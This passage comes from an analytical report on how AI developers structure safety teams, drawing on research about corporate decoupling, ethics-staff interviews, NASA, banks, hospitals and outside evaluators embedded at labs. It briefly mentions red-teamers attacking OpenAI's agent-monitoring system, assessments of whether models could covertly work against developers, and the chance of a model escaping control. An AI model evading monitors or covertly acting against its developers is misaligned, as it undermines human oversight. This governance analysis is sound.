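They also checked whether a company shared directors with others that had left their buyback plans unused, since its executives could learn from those companies that nobody would punish them for doing the same. Their statistical model controlled for factors including cash flow, debt, size, stock returns and industry, and corrected for possible differences between companies with and without buyback plans.

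Companies with more powerful chief executives carried out less of their plans, but the effect was small. A one-point rise in the power index, roughly one standard deviation, was associated with a drop of 0.4 percentage points in yearly purchases. Shared directors made more difference. A firm bought about 2 points less a year if the companies it shared directors with had carried out none of their plans than if they had all carried them out in full. When the firm's chief executive was one point more powerful than average, the difference was about 3.5 points.

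Companies with more of their stock held by pension funds and other large investors carried out less of their plans. Westphal and Zajac suggest that these investors can't easily sell their large stakes and may be too easily satisfied by formal signs of good management. Surveys that ask AI companies to name their safety teams could have a similar weakness.

Many companies also adopted plans to tie their chief executive's pay to long-term results, but in 54% of cases they never granted any shares under the plan. Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, found that not granting shares was more common at companies with powerful chief executives or poor past performance. Early adopters were more likely to intend to carry out their plans, while later ones may have mainly wanted to look responsible.

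*Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998) used ten years of data on more than 400 companies and found that investors could react favorably to plans that companies announced but never carried out. Such plans also made stronger reforms less likely. If safety teams work the same way, a weak team could do harm by reducing pressure for something better, such as an outside body that can block a release.

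However, a safety team does at least some work every day, unlike an unused buyback plan. The studies also cover companies that adopted a policy and neglected it, not companies that openly dropped one, so they are better evidence about how OpenAI might have treated Superalignment while it existed than about why OpenAI closed it.

### What AI ethics staff told interviewers

In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues conducted 26 semi-structured interviews with people working on responsible AI in industry. The most common complaints were that nobody was accountable, that the company's incentives didn't reward their work, and that decision-makers reacted only to outside pressure. The researchers then presented early findings at a workshop during a machine learning conference. One recommendation from the workshop was to give people at several levels of a company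 the power to veto.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, most of whom worked or had worked on AI ethics at technology companies. They built on *Owning Ethics* (2019), in which Metcalf, Moss and boyd argued that ethics work conflicts with Silicon Valley's faith in technical solutions, merit and markets. Ali and colleagues looked for more practical obstacles and found that frequent reorganizations were one. An intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out which projects people had already tried.

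Reorganizations can be especially disruptive for ethics staff because their work often depends on personal relationships. Most of those interviewed had no formal authority over products and had to persuade product managers, who controlled the time and money. One interviewee avoided words like "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. Someone who has spent a year winning over a product manager may have to start again when that manager moves. A reorganization can therefore reduce the effect of safety work even if everyone on the safety team keeps the same job, and this loss would not appear in headcount figures.

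A few people described a more formal process, which they mostly liked. Product teams had to complete an impact assessment, and a committee had to approve sensitive uses. Elsewhere, ethics staff could be nearly invisible. Ali and colleagues also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies whether they had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. Of the six who replied, only one had.

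Without a formal process, raising an objection is personally risky. One interviewee, whom the researchers call Dave, had started his company's AI ethics work but left because he expected to be the one who had to tell a team to cancel a launch, with nothing to protect him if he did. Many interviewees thought the risks were greater for people from marginalized backgrounds, and several mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026 raised similar fears.

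Both studies are small, and the people who agreed to talk may not be typical. Many of the people Ali and colleagues approached declined, some because of nondisclosure agreements, so the study could be missing the worst experiences as well as the best. The interviews also predate most of the reorganizations at frontier developers. They deal mainly with fairness and ethics work, and staff who test whether models could help someone make biological weapons, under a written framework, may have more authority. The studies are good evidence that ethics staff can lack power even when they have a team and a title, but weaker evidence of how often this happens.

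### Five explanations and their predictions

Decoupling is only one possible reason for absorbing a team. A company might really want to integrate safety work into its products, or it might need to cut costs. It might have lost the person who held the team together. Or it might be growing so fast that it reorganizes everything, including safety. The intern with three bosses thought technology companies treated their organization charts like their products, constantly making small changes to see what worked better.

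Each explanation leads to different expectations about what happens after the team closes:

| Explanation | Review rights | Staff | Publications | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupling | Stay in the written policy but have little effect | Many leave or drift into other work | Policies and principles continue, while critical research dries up | Objections rarely change a launch |
| Real integration | Pass to named people who get involved earlier | Most stay and keep working on safety | Continue, with more co-authors from product teams | More early changes and fewer late delays |
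| Cost cutting | Lapse or pass to fewer people | Layoffs, with similar cuts in other departments | Fall | Reviews take longer or cover fewer products |
| Loss of a leader | Weaken until someone takes over | Departures cluster around the leader's | Continue for some months, then fall | Fewer objections reach top executives |
| Ordinary restructuring | Stay the same | Normal turnover, while unrelated teams also move | Little lasting change | Little lasting change |

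Delayed releases are the hardest of these signs to interpret. If safety staff delayed two launches in the year before they joined a product team and none in the year after, they may have fixed problems earlier, or their new managers may have ignored their concerns. An outsider would need to know what changed before launch to tell which happened. Real integration should leave traces, such as training tasks that developers dropped or safeguards they added because safety staff asked them to.

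Decoupling is also easy to confuse with ordinary restructuring. If a team never had any influence, releases will look the same before and after the company closes it, as they would in an ordinary restructuring. Only evidence from before the closure, such as a list of the team's requests and managers' responses, can distinguish the two.

A gap between promise and practice does not show that anyone intended it. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews and found that companies under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local managers responded without coordination across the company, the gap could be deliberate or unplanned. For example, an AI company's chief executive might sincerely promise computing power to a safety team, while the managers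 who allocate it each quarter give it to more urgent projects.

### Applying the predictions to OpenAI and Microsoft

Decoupling and the loss of leaders each explain part of what happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team fairly well. The refused requests for compute came before the closure, so they are evidence of decoupling while the team still existed, but they don't explain why OpenAI closed it in May 2024. The departures of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike explain the closure, unless integration had already begun, as OpenAI said. An earlier start would favor real integration or ordinary restructuring as the explanation.

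Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate of how many AGI safety staff had left OpenAI suggests far more than normal turnover. This makes it less likely that the team was closed as part of an ordinary restructuring, or to integrate its work in a way that staff believed in. But several safety researchers had left before the closure, so the closure can't have caused their departures. Cost cutting is also a poor explanation, because OpenAI was still growing and reassigned the team's remaining members.

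The other predictions are less useful here. Superalignment worked on future systems, and there is no public sign that it could delay a release, so it had no known review rights to lose. Tracking the former members' papers over several years could help. The best evidence would be how much compute their projects received after the move. A clear increase would support OpenAI's claim of real integration, whatever had happened before.

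The two reorganizations of Microsoft's Ethics and Society team probably had different causes. Cost cutting explains the March 2023 layoffs, which were part of much larger job cuts, but it does not explain the October 2022 reorganization well, because most of the members who left the team then stayed at Microsoft. The pressure for speed that John Montgomery described to the team could have led Microsoft to move its ethics specialists into product teams so they could help sooner, or to break up their team so they would object less.

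Microsoft's later reviews and its network of champions are evidence against the simplest version of decoupling, in which a company writes a policy and does nothing to carry it out. But it is unclear how much influence the old team had, because its members and Microsoft gave different accounts of how the company responded to the team's memo on Bing Image Creator.

If the members were right, the closure removed advisers the company could already ignore, and it is unclear whether the champions do better. Microsoft could help answer this by publishing the share of recommendations that product teams followed before and after the closure. A fall from 60% to 20%, for example, would make it hard to argue that the oversight work had really been integrated.

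### Can decoupling theory be wrong?

Critics of decoupling theory can object that it fits any outcome. Its supporters can say that a weak safety team is for show, that closing the team means safety never mattered, and that hiring 50 more people only makes the display more convincing. Allowing for accidental decoupling, as Crilly and colleagues do, makes the theory more realistic but also harder to refute, because a company's good intentions no longer count against the theory.

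The best reply is that the theory can make predictions about which companies will have the widest gaps, and these can fail. Westphal and Zajac chose a measure that didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the companies' motives. If powerful chief executives had carried out as much of their buyback plans as weak ones did, the main prediction would have been wrong. Some of their other predictions failed or got only weak support. For example, a company's own record of unused buyback plans had a clear effect by itself in only one of the four versions of their model.

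They also considered the objection that companies might have dropped their buybacks for innocent reasons, such as a lawsuit or a price war. But there is no obvious reason such events would be more common at companies with powerful chief executives, so their effects should mostly cancel out across hundreds of companies.

That reply works less well for AI developers, because there are too few of them for innocent reasons to cancel out. They also seldom make promises as measurable as a number of shares. OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute is an exception that allows a rough test. Sam Altman presumably had more power over the board after he returned as chief executive in November 2023, so the theory predicts a wider gap between the pledge and what the team received. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortages got worse around then. But Sutskever lost his influence at the same time, and the team's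 loss of a leader could also explain worse shortages. A better test would be a company where the chief executive gained power over the board while the head of safety kept their job and standing.

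## Separate safety units or safety staff inside research and product teams

Breaking up a safety team could improve or worsen safety work, whether the company did it only to save money or because it sincerely wanted integration. The arguments for each structure rest on claims about how people behave in organizations, and researchers in other fields have tested some of those claims.

### The case for integration

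Mark Chen made the case for integration when OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive in July 2026. He said that safety work should be "integrated with frontier-model development", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which relays Wired's report. His argument has three premises:

- Developers make many of the decisions that affect safety early, long before a release.
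- Safety staff who work alongside the people building a model see more and can act sooner.
- Faster releases need closer coordination.

Good evidence supports the premise about early decisions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's pre-release tests had missed, so the company paused access and built new tests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier. But Apollo concludes from this that outsiders need the same access as employees. Testers need to see a model early, but they can do so without reporting to the same manager as the people training it.

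Staff who work close to a system sometimes see more than outsiders do, but not always. Google's AGI safety team could install its misuse probes in Gemini because it worked closely with the model's developers. But people can also stop noticing flaws in a system they know well. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, although OpenAI's own staff presumably knew the system far better. Even when staff do see a problem, the company may not act on it. Some of OpenAI's testers had doubts about the sycophantic GPT-4o update before its launch, and the company released it anyway.

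Chen is right that speed makes coordination harder. If a central team needs ten working days to review a model, that is a sixth of a 60-day release cycle but half of a 20-day one. Reviewers who work with the developers can start before the model is finished. But a company can also slow its releases, as OpenAI did that August.

Chen's premises are therefore good reasons to put safety staff near the work. They are weaker reasons to change whom those staff answer to.

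### The case for independence

Supporters of separate safety units argue that people who assess a model should not answer to those rewarded for releasing it. A manager can weaken a bad result without suppressing it by repeatedly asking for one more test, moving the tester to a different project, or marking him down as hard to work with. Other testers will probably notice how he was treated.

No company can fully remove this conflict. Even if a safety unit reports directly to the chief executive, the chief executive also benefits when the company releases models, and the safety researchers may own shares.

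The other argument for independence is that somebody must see all the risks together. Suppose five teams each accept a 1% chance that their part of a release causes a serious accident. If the risks are independent, the company has accepted a nearly 5% chance of at least one such accident, although nobody approved that total. In its 2023 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised a "broad holistic view of risks" as well as deep study of each category.

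TNW gives the best objection, that a central team can become a place where people file warnings instead of acting on them. This is a real danger for a team that only writes reports. But keeping an overview takes only a few people, while testing models and building safeguards takes many, so a developer could keep a small central group and place most of its safety staff in its research and product teams. This would have answered part of the criticism OpenAI faced in the dispute over its Preparedness team.

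### Evidence from spaceflight, banks and hospitals

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers requested images of the wing three times, but NASA never obtained any. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that safety staff had attended the relevant meetings but had not raised questions independently. Their organization depended on the shuttle program for most of its funding.

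The Board recommended that NASA headquarters take direct authority over the program's safety staff and fund them separately. It wanted an independent engineering authority to control technical requirements and any exceptions to them. But it also found that NASA's system safety engineers were too cut off from mainstream engineering and had too little influence on design.

An accident investigation can show in detail how a safety organization failed, but it has no comparison group. NASA's later record is too short to make up for this. The agency lost two shuttles in its first 113 missions and none in the next 22. At the earlier loss rate, it would still have had about a two-in-three chance of 22 safe flights.

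Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the risk management of just over 70 large US bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was a senior executive whose pay was close to the chief executive's, or if the board's risk committee met often. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, less risk of extreme losses and better returns during the crisis.

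In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) compared the stock returns and return on equity of US banks during the 2007–2008 crisis. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better than banks where the officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. More familiar signs of good governance, such as an independent board, mostly had no clear link to performance or were linked to worse performance.

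Neither study proves that the structure caused the better results, because a cautious bank may both give its risk officer more power and make fewer risky loans. In addition, stock returns measure shareholders' losses, which may differ from the harm to others.

For embedded staff, the best comparable evidence I would put beside these studies comes from medicine.

 

Leape and colleagues (1999) studied what happened when a senior pharmacist joined doctors on their rounds in an intensive care unit. Preventable harm from prescribing errors fell by 66%, from 10.4 to 3.5 cases per 1,000 patient-days. In a similar unit without the pharmacist, the rate did not fall (10.9 before and 12.4 after). The doctors accepted 362 of the pharmacist's 366 recommendations.

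The study covered only two units, but it had a comparison group and measured harm directly. The evidence for software security is weaker because it relies on organizations' assessments of themselves. TNW notes that many security organizations have moved specialists into engineering teams and called the change an improvement.

Doctors could usually follow the pharmacist's advice with little trouble, and they had no reason to want a wrong dose. NASA's managers would have had to disrupt a mission to act on the engineers' worries. Embedding seems to work well when both sides want the same thing and a mistake is easy to fix, while independence matters more when a finding would be a serious setback for the people who receive it. AI safety staff sometimes do work like the pharmacist's, such as suggesting a better training task, but telling executives to postpone a launch puts them in a position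 closer to that of the NASA engineers.

Other differences also limit how far this evidence applies to AI developers. A bank can measure its bad loans and limit its exposure in dollars, but AI developers have no agreed way to measure the chance that a model will escape their control. Bank risk officers mostly check other people's decisions, whereas alignment researchers also invent training methods, so separating them from research would have greater drawbacks. NASA flew the same basic shuttle for two decades and had records of earlier foam strikes, but frontier models change every few months, and an assessor who works at a distance can quickly fall behind. The lesson about funding probably transfers best, because staff anywhere may hesitate to challenge the people who control their budget.

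### Combined designs

A developer can embed safety specialists in research or product teams and still give them a second reporting line. For example, a biosecurity tester could take her daily tasks from the post-training team, while the head of safety decides her pay and promotion and hears her objections.

It matters a lot which manager controls a safety employee's career. Wells Fargo employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts that customers had not authorized. In 2017, the bank's independent directors reported that the risk managers who led risk assessment inside its business units had answered mainly to the heads of those units.

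The three lines model, which is common in banking, divides responsibility for risk among three groups. The first line builds and sells the product and manages its risks day to day. The second line is made up of risk and compliance specialists who advise and challenge the first. The third line, internal audit, checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board.

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett suggested how AI companies could adopt the model, with research and product teams as the first line. He argued that the model could expose risks nobody was covering and help the board oversee management. At OpenAI, Mia Glaese's job now combines parts of the first two lines, which makes an independent third line more valuable.

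Schuett developed that idea in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. He proposed auditors who would be independent of senior management, tell the board whether the company's risk management worked, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. He also warned that auditors add friction, that executives can capture them, and that they help only if they can recognize bad practice. That last condition may be the hardest to meet, because few people can judge whether a test for hidden misbehavior is any good, and many of those people probably already work for the developers.

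### Outside evaluators inside the company

Outsiders can bring expertise without depending on the company for promotion. In September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with employee-level access, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Later that month, executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document containing a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

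Evaluators and researchers soon proposed stricter terms. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), with more than 100 signatories, asked that evaluators control what they publish, have no other significant business with the company, and get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommended continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear ways to escalate serious findings.

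By early December, Anthropic and OpenAI had announced several arrangements. The table draws on Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Zvi:

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
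| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Four months; restricted contact with staff |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; scope of a second assessment not agreed |
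| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs, by analyzing models' internal computations | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to the September promises. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto the findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reported that Anthropic compared such evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, though it admitted the parallel was imperfect. One difference is that a regulator chooses the bank examiners, while Anthropic chose METR.

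Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, a consulting firm, is less independent. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. This appears to conflict with the Forum's condition about other business.

OpenAI's pilots give assessors far less access than employees have. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed allowed to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can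 ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Zvi pointed out that none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which would be one of an internal auditor's main tasks. Mother Jones objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the assessors' own announcements confirm that the terms differ.

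Outside reviewers have been willing to publish unwelcome conclusions. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It is less clear that outside reviewers have enough capacity. The team that investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site and relied on AI agents for much of the analysis, though it considered their judgment significantly worse than that of human researchers. At Anthropic, METR has about one evaluator for every 880 employees, so it can check the company's safety staff but can't replace them.

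Published accounts of these arrangements do not mention any power to stop a release. An evaluator who found a serious danger would have to persuade someone inside the company, or Zico Kolter's panel at OpenAI, to act on it.
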